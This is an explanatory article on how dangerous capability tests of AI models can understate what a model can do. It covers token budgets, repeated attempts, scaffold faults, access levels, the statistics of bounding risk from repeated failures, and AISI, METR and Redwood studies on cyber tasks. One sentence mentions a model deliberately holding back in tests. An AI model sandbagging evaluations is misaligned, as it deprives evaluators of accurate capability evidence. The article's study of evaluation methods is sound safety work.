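# How measured dangerous capability depends on the tester's time, effort and access

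## How a model is tested for dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some also let government institutes and independent groups run tests. The results influence whether a developer releases the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Most of the good evidence on how far to trust these results comes from cyberattack tasks rather than biology, which has fewer studies. In cyberattack tasks, a program can check the outcome and a failed attempt hurts nobody.

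A model that passes a test has shown that it can do the task. Failure is harder to interpret. The task may be beyond the model, or the tester may have stopped the run too early, tried too few times, supplied poor tools, or used a version of the model that refuses requests resembling crimes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) likens the common practice of allowing one answer on a modest budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. Outside actors (people or groups, other than the developer and its testers, who might use the model to do harm) will not keep to the same limits.

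### One test from start to finish

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The tester picks a way the model could cause harm, designs a stand-in task, and tries to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the tester triggers some action, such as holding back the release. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in much this way. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the harm as an attack that the model carries out by itself on a company network to which someone has already given it access.

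Testers cannot responsibly let a model attack a real company's network, so AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 linked steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers also use smaller capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, the "flag". A CTF tests one or a few skills in isolation, while a range tests whether the model can chain them. In biology, the tests are less like the harm they stand in for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with AI help. Testers cannot observe that, but they can check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

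A language model on its own only produces text, so testers next wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, calls the model and scaffold together an "agent". The tester must also decide when to stop. Models read and write text in word fragments called tokens, and a token budget caps how many the model may use in one attempt. AISI set it at 100 million for The Last Ones. A token budget is the usual way to limit test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training.

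Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out the model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools, more compute or retraining. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The chance of success in a single attempt is pass@1, here roughly 30%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

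pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

so a pass@1 of 30% gives a pass@5 of about 83%. Ten attempts are few, and both figures are rough. Testers who have results on many tasks often convert them into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. All of these numbers are forms of measured capability, the score a model reaches under a stated budget and setup.

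The last step is to infer what the model could do outside the test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. It did not claim more because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded even less from the model's failure on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that network, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with the industrial part. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so they had not reached saturation, the point at which more budget no longer raises the score.

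### Five things a tester can spend

In a hypothetical CTF, a freight company's web server holds the flag in a file that only the administrator can open. To read it, the solver has to find an old backup of the site's source code, notice that the site computes its password-reset codes from the time of day, and use that flaw to log in as the administrator. A skilled person would need about five hours. A tester gives the public version of a model one attempt, with 2 million tokens and an off-the-shelf scaffold. The model does not find the flag and scores zero.

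The simplest explanation for the failure is that the model had too little compute per attempt. It found the backup but ran out of tokens halfway through the source code. With 20 million tokens, it would have reached the flaw. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens, while short tasks still get a full attempt.

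A model that can do a task may still fail an attempt through bad luck. Suppose it usually chases a false lead in its first few minutes and succeeds only the one time in ten that it looks for a backup. A single attempt then fails 90% of the time, but 20 attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The number of attempts is therefore a separate budget. Extra attempts help an outside attacker only if the task is resettable, meaning that he can retry it from the same starting state without penalty. He can do this with a copy of the program on his own machine, but not with a live server that locks the account and alerts its owner after one wrong guess. He also has to recognise the attempt that worked, which is easy with a flag and much harder with, say, twenty different laboratory protocols.

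For the same money, a tester can give a model one attempt of twenty million tokens or ten attempts of two million each, but one option cannot always replace the other. If the model is only halfway through the source code when it reaches the two-million-token limit, all ten short attempts will fail at that point.

More tokens would not help if the fault lay in the scaffold. For example, the scaffold might shorten long outputs to save space and always cut the line of code that contains the flaw the model is looking for. An engineer with time to work on the prompts and tools could spot this in the record of the run and fix it in an hour. In guidance from March 2024, METR calls such failures "spurious" and asks testers to correct for them before counting the score. But testers can also help too much. Reminding the model to look for backups is elicitation, while naming the flaw in the prompt does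 much of the task for it.

The model may also have refused. Developers train their public models to turn down requests that look harmful, and forging a password reset looks harmful. What the tester can do about this depends on the rights the developer grants over the model:

- With the public interface alone, the tester can only rephrase the request and hope.
- A helpful-only model, a version trained to comply and not to refuse harmful requests, removes the obstacle.
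- Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards, goes beyond refusals. The tester could train the model on a few hundred solved puzzles of the same type and so improve its skill.
- With the weights, the model's numerical parameters, the tester can retrain or alter it in any way at all.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rights into black-box access (sending text and reading what comes back), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data) and white-box access (full access to the internals). A helpful-only model counts as black-box in this scheme, because the tester still sees only text. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the public has white-box access from the day of release,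 and a tester who had less was working under tighter limits than the public. With a closed model, the tester can have more access than the public. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports results on a hardened range with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use.

The remaining budget is calendar days, which differ from working hours because much of the work has to happen in order. A long run takes a night, someone reads the results in the morning, the repair exposes another fault, and a round of fine-tuning may take most of a week. A second engineer does not help much if access opens on Monday and results are due on Friday. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, since they lack the time to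 design new tests, build a scaffold to suit the task or repeat failed runs. An outside actor can keep working for as long as the model is available, and can use techniques that other users publish in the meantime.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester obtained and the score that more or better elicitation would obtain. In the invented case, it could be the full difference between failure and success. A tester who has only a score of zero cannot tell which budget was too small, or whether the puzzle was too hard for the model.

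### Lower and upper bounds

A success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. Later tests cannot lower that bound unless the original test was faulty, for instance because the solution was in the model's training data or a lucky guess could pass. A failure does not set an upper bound, because the model might still succeed with a different setup.

A developer who plans to release a model because it cannot do some dangerous thing is making a claim about the most the model can do, but a test shows only the least it can do. Barnett and Thiergart identify the assumption needed to get from one to the other, which is that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if testers could not get it to do well on the stand-in task. This holds only if the testers elicited the model's abilities adequately and anyone causing the real harm would have to be able to do the stand-in task. If there is another route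 to the harm, a model could fail the stand-in and still be dangerous.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a decision can depend on whether tests set an upper bound on a model's capability. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, though it had not shown that Astra had reached it. Smaller differences in capability can matter too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could put it on different sides of a risk threshold.

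One remedy is to add a safety margin to the measured score to allow for capability that the tests did not bring out. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and keeping the margins conservative. That seems right, but choosing the size of the margin well requires an estimate of the elicitation gap. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue for releasing a model based on what it cannot do in cyberattacks, calls for evidence about the elicitation, including a documented process and records of individual runs that independent reviewers can check.

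Another remedy is to limit the claim to what particular people could do with the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. Yet it allows that for misuse, testers need only consider what humans can get out of the model, which is much less than everything the model could ever do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* builds on the same idea. The testers stand in for the outside actors, and their failure is informative to the extent that they had at least as much labour and skill. On this view, a useful upper bound always applies to a particular actor, such as a lone criminal with a few thousand dollars or a state with a large staff. Repeated failures can support it only under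 conditions that the testers have to argue for.

### From 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 METR published guidance along with an experiment in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, so a cap on tokens did little harm at the time. That November *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, used its title phrase for a wider problem, that the tests needed for rigorous safety claims could outrun existing tests in number and quality. Apollo also said the field had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". (In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "evaluation gap" instead means the difference between how models perform in pre-release tests and in the real world.) In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that, at least on cyber tasks, models released since November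 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. McFadyen and colleagues then found that fixed budgets also understate newer models on several other kinds of task, though not on all. By August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stated that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

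## When failed attempts can support an upper limit

A developer cannot observe every outside attempt to misuse its model, so Redwood Research proposes that it observe its own testers' attempts instead. The testers must be a "bounding adversary", meaning a team at least as dangerous as the people they stand in for.

### Testers as stand-ins for outside actors

Redwood's example is a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) of 100 full-time contractors, who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone attackers combined and are individually more skilled. Their results can support an upper limit as long as lone attackers would not find a better use of the model than the contractors did, even if the contractors missed the best possible one.

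Total labour also depends on how long people work. A hundred contractors working for three weeks put in 300 person-weeks, about as much as six people working for a year, and a model may be available for more than a year. The variety of attempts matters too, because a hundred people with the same instructions and scaffold may try fewer different ideas than a dozen people working independently.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which is otherwise sceptical of upper limits, accepts in principle that testers' failures can stand in for attackers' failures, but sets stricter conditions. Testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and they must cover every route to harm that an attacker could use. They can gain an advantage from access that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. They lose most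 of this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Testers may have no advantage over a state, and they would struggle to find out because states classify what their own teams can do.

Redwood also concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a team that stands in for everyone who works on machine learning. Thousands of people keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods after the tests end, so a failed attempt supports an upper limit only on what lone attackers could do with the methods available at the time. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly notes that GPT-2, an early and weak language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that it is hard to rule out later scaffolds making an AI system dangerous. A developer who argues that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe therefore has to show a large margin.

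Redwood proposes forecasting how much methods will improve and retesting as they do. Each round of tests assumes that conditions are fixed for the time being. The testers can keep up with the lone attackers because both can read the same new research. METR includes some of the forecast in the test itself by aiming for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement. Retesting helps only while the model is solely on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. After a theft or an open release, a new test can reveal the danger, but the developer can no longer recall the model.

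A model that deliberately held back in tests would also undermine the limit, because the testers' failures would not show what the model would do for someone else.

### The statistics of repeated failure

Even if testers and outside actors were equally skilled, either side could be lucky. The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives an actor's chance of success in k attempts, but the tester does not know p. The tester has only a run of n failures, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

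(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten failures in ten runs, the upper limit on p is 26%. If p were higher than that, ten straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The limit is not a best guess, since p could be zero. But the ten failures do not rule out a p of 26%, and at that rate an actor with twenty tries would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. For longer runs of n straight failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is about 3% after a hundred failures and about 0.3% after a thousand.

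To limit a particular actor, the tester works backwards. Suppose that an outside actor has 1,000 tries and the developer wants his overall chance of success to be at most 5%. Then (1 − p)^1000 must be at least 0.95, so p can be no more than about 1 in 19,500. Ruling out anything higher at 95% confidence takes about 58,000 failures without a single success. In general, if the developer will tolerate a chance ε that an actor with k tries succeeds, the number of failures it needs is

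n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

| Tries the actor has | Failures needed to limit his chance to 50% | To 10% | To 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 59 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 585 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | 4,322 | 28,434 | 58,404 |

At the 5% level, the tester needs about 58 failures for every try the actor has. That may be practical for short puzzles. But for an actor with 1,000 tries at a cyber range, the tester would need about 58,000 failed attempts, which would use 5.8 trillion tokens at AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

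By this standard, testers who only match the actor's number of tries learn almost nothing. If they make 1,000 attempts and all fail, an actor with 1,000 tries could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 58,000 is the number of failures needed to rule out a higher risk for one particular model. This is compatible with Redwood's argument that testers need only be as good as the people they stand in for, because that argument concerns how often a policy of testing would mislead a developer, judged before anyone sees the results. Let x be the chance that 1,000 tries produce at least one success. The chance that the testers fail 1,000 times and the actor then succeeds is (1 − x) × x, which is never more than 25%. If the testers make ten times as many attempts as the actor, that chance is never more than about 3.5%.

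### When attempts are not alike

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, that the outside actor uses the same method as the testers on an equally hard task, and that nobody learns from one attempt to the next.

Real attackers learn from failure. Suppose an actor starts with a 0.1% chance of success per try, and each failure teaches him enough to raise that chance by 5% of its current value. Over 100 tries, he would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10% if he learned nothing. A tester who makes thousands of fresh attempts from the same starting point measures the 0.1% accurately but misses most of the risk. To measure that risk, testers would have to work as the actor does, reading each failed run and changing the method before the next.

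Testers' failures can also share a cause. A faulty scaffold that cuts off the crucial line of code will do so on every run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to work out what this costs. Let q₁ be the chance that the tester's method brings out the harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the risk is acceptable. Each independent failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

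(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of test prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much evidence, if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of drawing out harm from a dangerous model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one. When q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed attempt provides no evidence.

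The same ratio limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scaffold has a fault that would hide a dangerous capability on every run. Then a dangerous model has at least a 10% chance of failing every time, so an unbroken record of failures can cut the odds of danger by a factor of ten at most, however many runs the testers do. If a dangerous model would succeed on 1% of sound attempts, the chance that it fails them all through bad luck drops below the 10% chance of a fault after about 230 runs. Past that point the tester would do better to spend money on a second scaffold, built by different people, than on more runs with the first.

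Long tasks raise the further problem of what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Testers often split a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one, because complete successes are too rare to measure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a test supports when every run fails. They take a published record in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten runs at each of four milestones, and ask how many attempts an outside actor could make before the chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

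If every failure sends the actor back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts by a proof on paper, or 185 by a computer-assisted one. If he keeps each milestone he has passed, it covers only 10, because he then needs any four successes rather than four in a row. The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone. At that rate, 100 attempts would finish the task less than 1% of the time with full resets and about 98% of the time with progress kept. A hacker who keeps a stolen password has kept his progress, while a laboratory worker who has to start again with fresh material after a failed step is closer to a full reset.

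Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that multiplying small probabilities can understate an actor's chance of success when the outcomes share a cause. Suppose a single hidden condition, true in 10% of campaigns, decides whether every attempt in that campaign succeeds. Tests from fresh starts would then find a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives an actor with two attempts a 1% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 10%. Their limits hold only if the rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those an actor would reach at every point in a real campaign, which the test itself cannot check.

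### Strict guarantees and probabilistic limits

Some people doubt that any amount of testing can bound what a model can do. When Apollo Research wrote that the field could close the gap between the tests it has and the tests it needs, a commenter, jbash, asked why anyone should be sure that effective tests can exist "even in principle", and suspected wishful thinking. Teixeira, a research director at PIBBSS, added that it would take a far deeper science of AI to declare a system incapable of something regardless of what techniques people later invent. He expected tests that observe only behaviour to provide at most a library of good methods, better data on trends, and an expert judgement that the risk was acceptable.

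Apollo's reply distinguished strict guarantees from probabilistic limits. A strict guarantee would resemble a mathematical proof that the model will not do something even with future elicitation, and Apollo agreed that tests cannot provide one. A probabilistic limit is a forecast with a range. For example, the developer estimates what a motivated actor could get from the model in four years by spending $1 million on enhancements, and acts if the upper end of the 95% range crosses a danger threshold. To make such a forecast, testers would record how much capability they had gained with their own money, labour and compute, and extrapolate to ten, a hundred or a thousand times those resources.

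Whether the extrapolation works depends on how elicitation improves. Thomas Kwa, who had recently done a work trial at METR, described two possibilities in the same discussion. In one, better scaffolds bring steadily smaller gains, so testers can extrapolate from a fitted curve. In the other, someone occasionally finds a method that makes an old model ten times better, and any range that allows for this is too wide to use. Kwa thought that only more data could show which is right, but leaned towards the first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports a result that favours the second, in which a new scaffold raised the share of a set of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5% to 71%. Testers who had fitted a curve to small improvements in the old scaffold would probably not have predicted that jump.

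Probabilistic limits already exist for simpler questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would reveal information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances if people asked far more often than the testers had. For each request, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, however small. A tester who only counts successes would record most of these requests as failures and lose those probabilities.

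They then used the fact that the most effective requests in a sample get more effective in a regular way as the sample grows. They converted each request's chance of success, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger samples. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider set of tests of the single most effective request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also found that risks measured on 30% of a set of 7,725 requests gave a reliable forecast for the other 70%.

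This avoids the need for tens of thousands of clean failures, but only under narrow conditions. The later requests must come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues assume that actors do not adapt. For most of their results, they measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas. That is much easier to measure than whether a model can guide someone through months of laboratory work, where the tester may never see a probability above zero.

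Kaur argues that testers can calculate which claims a clean record supports, so doubting all clean records goes too far. If a dangerous model would produce harm on 1% of prompts, requiring 299 clean prompts limits the risk of wrongly passing it to 5%, and some public test sets are larger than that. For much rarer harms, testers would need more prompts than they could feasibly run. In those cases, Kaur recommends that developers look for another kind of evidence instead of enlarging the test set.

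Because of the same difficulty, Barnett and Thiergart want rules that make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. These include the assumptions that the stand-in tasks are good, that elicitation is adequate, and that the developer has thought of all the important routes to harm. They believe developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and they want development to halt if the tests show unacceptable danger or the justification is inadequate.

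The halt is a political question, but the need to state assumptions follows from the arithmetic. Knowing that the model failed 58,000 times does not by itself put a limit on any actor's chance of success. A limit has to include its conditions, for example that an actor with 1,000 tries, the tester's scaffold and no learning between tries has at most a 5% chance of success, at 95% confidence. A regulator can then object to a specific condition, such as the assumption of no learning. Decisions about misuse don't need a strict guarantee, but they do need a limit whose conditions roughly match the actor in question, with a margin for the differences.

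### How testing investment affects when a danger is noticed

Developers keep producing stronger models while testers work, so a model can have a dangerous capability for some time before any test reveals it. During that time, the testers' attempts fail just as they would with a safe model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how long this delay lasts and how it depends on investment in tests.

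Their model has four inputs. There is a scale of danger, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and a threshold on it at which somebody would want to act. The true danger level of the newest AI system, y, rises over time. The last input is test sensitivity, r, which describes how good the available tests are at each level of the scale and which improves with investment. Testers estimate the danger as the highest level at which any test has succeeded. If y* is the threshold, the chance that they have noticed the crossing by the time the true level reaches y is

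1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

This closely resembles the formula for repeated attempts, with test sensitivity in place of the number of tries. Only sensitivity to dangers between the threshold and the system's true level helps show that the system has crossed the threshold. Tests for milder dangers cannot show this, however sensitive they are, and tests for more severe dangers find nothing because the system has not reached that level.

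In the simplest example, the threshold is 5, the danger rises by one level per time step, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The better tests reveal the crossing after half a time step on average, and the weaker ones after one and a half time steps. The weaker tests never detect it just under 10% of the time. Bova and colleagues then suppose that money for new tests runs out, so that sensitivity drops sharply above level 6. The better tests then miss the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker ones about 40%. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

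The main result is that delays become long when developers invest in tests up to the danger threshold but not beyond it. Bova and colleagues expect competition to push developers towards this, because harder tests take longer to build and rivals are about to release. The early tests then track the danger well for a while, so people come to trust them shortly before they stop working. But if developers spend the whole budget on tests at the threshold, nobody sees the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. They also recommend starting early, because developers who start late have less time to reach the same sensitivity and know less about the trend.

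The numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues did not fit them to real tests because published results do not show how sensitive a test is. The researchers also exclude false alarms and model only the lower bound that successes provide, leaving a matching model of upper limits to later work.

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, replaced some of the invented inputs with data. He used METR's measurements of time horizons, which had been doubling about every seven months, and found that tasks that take a human twice as long cost about twice as much to run. He then simulated testers who drop the longest and most expensive tasks when money is short, and asked when they would notice a model with a time horizon of about two weeks. Testers who used a weighted performance score noticed late, or never, unless they had nearly the full budget. Testers who estimated a time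 horizon, by fitting a curve to success rates at different task lengths, noticed on time even after large budget cuts.

That is encouraging for testers who cannot run the longest tasks, but the simulation favours the time-horizon method because the simulated models' success rates follow the type of curve that the method fits. The simulation also assumes that each model's measured success rate is its real one. Bova leaves to future work how far the measured rate falls below the real one when testers have too little time for elicitation.

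## Experiments that vary the compute spent on a task

Giving a model the same tasks with a larger compute budget is the simplest way to find out how far a test understates the model's capability. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular did this with parts of their private collections of cyber tasks, using models released in or before November 2025.

### Longer runs on cyber tasks

AISI let each attempt run to 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped the number of turns (passes through the model's working loop) at 1,000. Runs this long exceed what a model can process at once, so AISI used compaction, in which a tool condenses the earlier part of the run to make room for more, and Irregular used a similar method.

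Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models. In METR's 2024 experiment, agents had stopped improving at 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of AISI's limit. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If s is the success rate and T the budget, then roughly

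s(T) = a + b × log₂(T),

where b is the gain per doubling.

Testers can draw such a curve from a single set of runs. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper reuses AISI's cyber data, do this by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it solved its task. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a success at every budget from 12 million up and as a failure at every smaller one. This saves a great deal of money, but the curve can never fall as the budget grows, because each success also counts at every larger budget. The curve may also understate how well a model would do on a small budget if it knew the limit from the start and worked accordingly.

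Single runs were cheap. A run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. A run cost Irregular under $1 on the easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. The expense comes from repeating runs. At the $10 average, five attempts at each of the 71 CTFs in AISI's collection would cost about $3,600 per model.

AISI says that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it cannot tell exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold. The older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from the newer models themselves.

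### Extending the curve

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is log₂(25), or about 4.6, doublings of the smaller one, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the model would need another 3.7 doublings, or a budget of about 650 million tokens, to reach 50%.

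| Token budget | Success in one run | Cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |
| 650 million | 50% | $130 | $260 |

The cost estimates use a rate of 20 cents per million tokens of budget, which is AISI's $10 average cost per run divided by its 50-million-token limit. Runs stop when they succeed, so a run that uses its whole budget costs more than average. Scaling up from AISI's $60 maximum instead gives nearly $800 for the longest run.

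The last column shows Irregular's proposed measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI expected this measure to be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then fall, then rise again as extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations found this pattern on difficult tasks. AISI suggests setting the budget near the lowest point, to learn as much as possible about capability without overspending.

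That advice suits a tester who wants to know what an attack costs, but it can mislead one who wants to know what a model can do. If the hypothetical model follows the straight line, its cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 2.9 million tokens, where it succeeds less than 8% of the time. A criminal with thousands of interchangeable targets might well choose that budget. Someone who wants to break into one particular company would pay for the longer run, and a tester who stopped at the lowest cost per success would miss most of what the model could do for that attacker.

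The line is unreliable far beyond 50 million tokens. It reaches 100% at about 410 billion tokens, or $82,000 a run, and predicts values above 100% after that. It also describes an average over many tasks. AISI attributes the smooth rise to each larger budget bringing another batch of longer tasks within reach, so the slope depends on which tasks the testers happened to collect. The curve will flatten when the collection runs out of longer tasks, even if the model could have done harder ones. It will also flatten if the remaining tasks need a skill that the model lacks. On a single task, the success rate may instead stay at zero until the budget reaches the number of tokens the task requires, then rise quickly.

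An average success rate also does not show whether starting again would work better than running longer. If the model has a 30% chance of solving a resettable task, two independent attempts at 50 million tokens each will succeed at least once 51% of the time, for about $20 in total, making the $130 run unnecessary. But if the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, the average is still 30% and a second attempt adds nothing. A tester can distinguish these cases only by repeating each task and publishing the results for each one.

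### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on five public benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared spending a fixed total of tokens on one run with splitting it equally among two, five or ten runs.

At the largest token totals tested, ten short runs beat one long run on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria. On software and mathematics tasks, where the model works with tools and builds on its earlier steps, the gains were between 3 and 6 points and appeared only when the total was close to the maximum. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of repairs to real software, ten short runs overtook one long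 run only at a total between 23 and 30 million tokens. With less than that, each short run ended before it had got far enough.

Newer models gained less from splitting a token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the test used only twelve problems. Testers found that a few restarts made up for a small token cap on older models, but this may not hold for newer ones.

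A task counts as solved in these scores if any of the ten runs is right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right one. McFadyen and colleagues tested part of that assumption by telling the model, in half the runs, whether each answer it submitted was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to resubmit added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On FrontierMath and two other benchmarks, the feedback made no clear difference to eventual success.

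AISI's cyber runs all had such feedback, which suits most hacking but would be too generous for most laboratory work.

### Where more compute adds little

In July 2026, AISI based a wider report on the results from seven benchmarks, five of them public and two its own cyber tests. For the public benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how much the average score rose between the largest budget testers commonly use and the largest in the experiment.

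| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets testers already give models there. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The gains in the first two rows also varied widely between models.

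On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the very small common budget. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. But the models did not spend 10 million tokens on a medical question. The experiment ended a run once a model had submitted three answers in a row with the same meaning, as happened in at least 99% of the HealthBench runs. The result therefore shows that the models ran out of new answers, but not what they would have done with millions of tokens of further research, for which they had no tools. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold may have suited the task badly, or that the grader may have been unable to detect further improvement.

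HealthBench is still closer than a hacking puzzle to a test of whether a model gives good advice on biology, so its results give some reason to expect token caps to matter less on such a test. This evidence is weak because the questions concern patient care and none of the seven benchmarks tests making a pathogen. The large gain from ten separate answers also suggests that more compute can help on questions like HealthBench's.

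On the cyber tasks, the curves had not levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it falls below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, judged from the last doubling before the limit:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2),

where y is the score in percentage points. AISI's hypothetical model, at 5.4 points per doubling, has a g of about 18. All ten models that AISI ran on its CTFs were still above 1 at 50 million tokens, so for every one of them the score at that budget is a lower bound with more to come.

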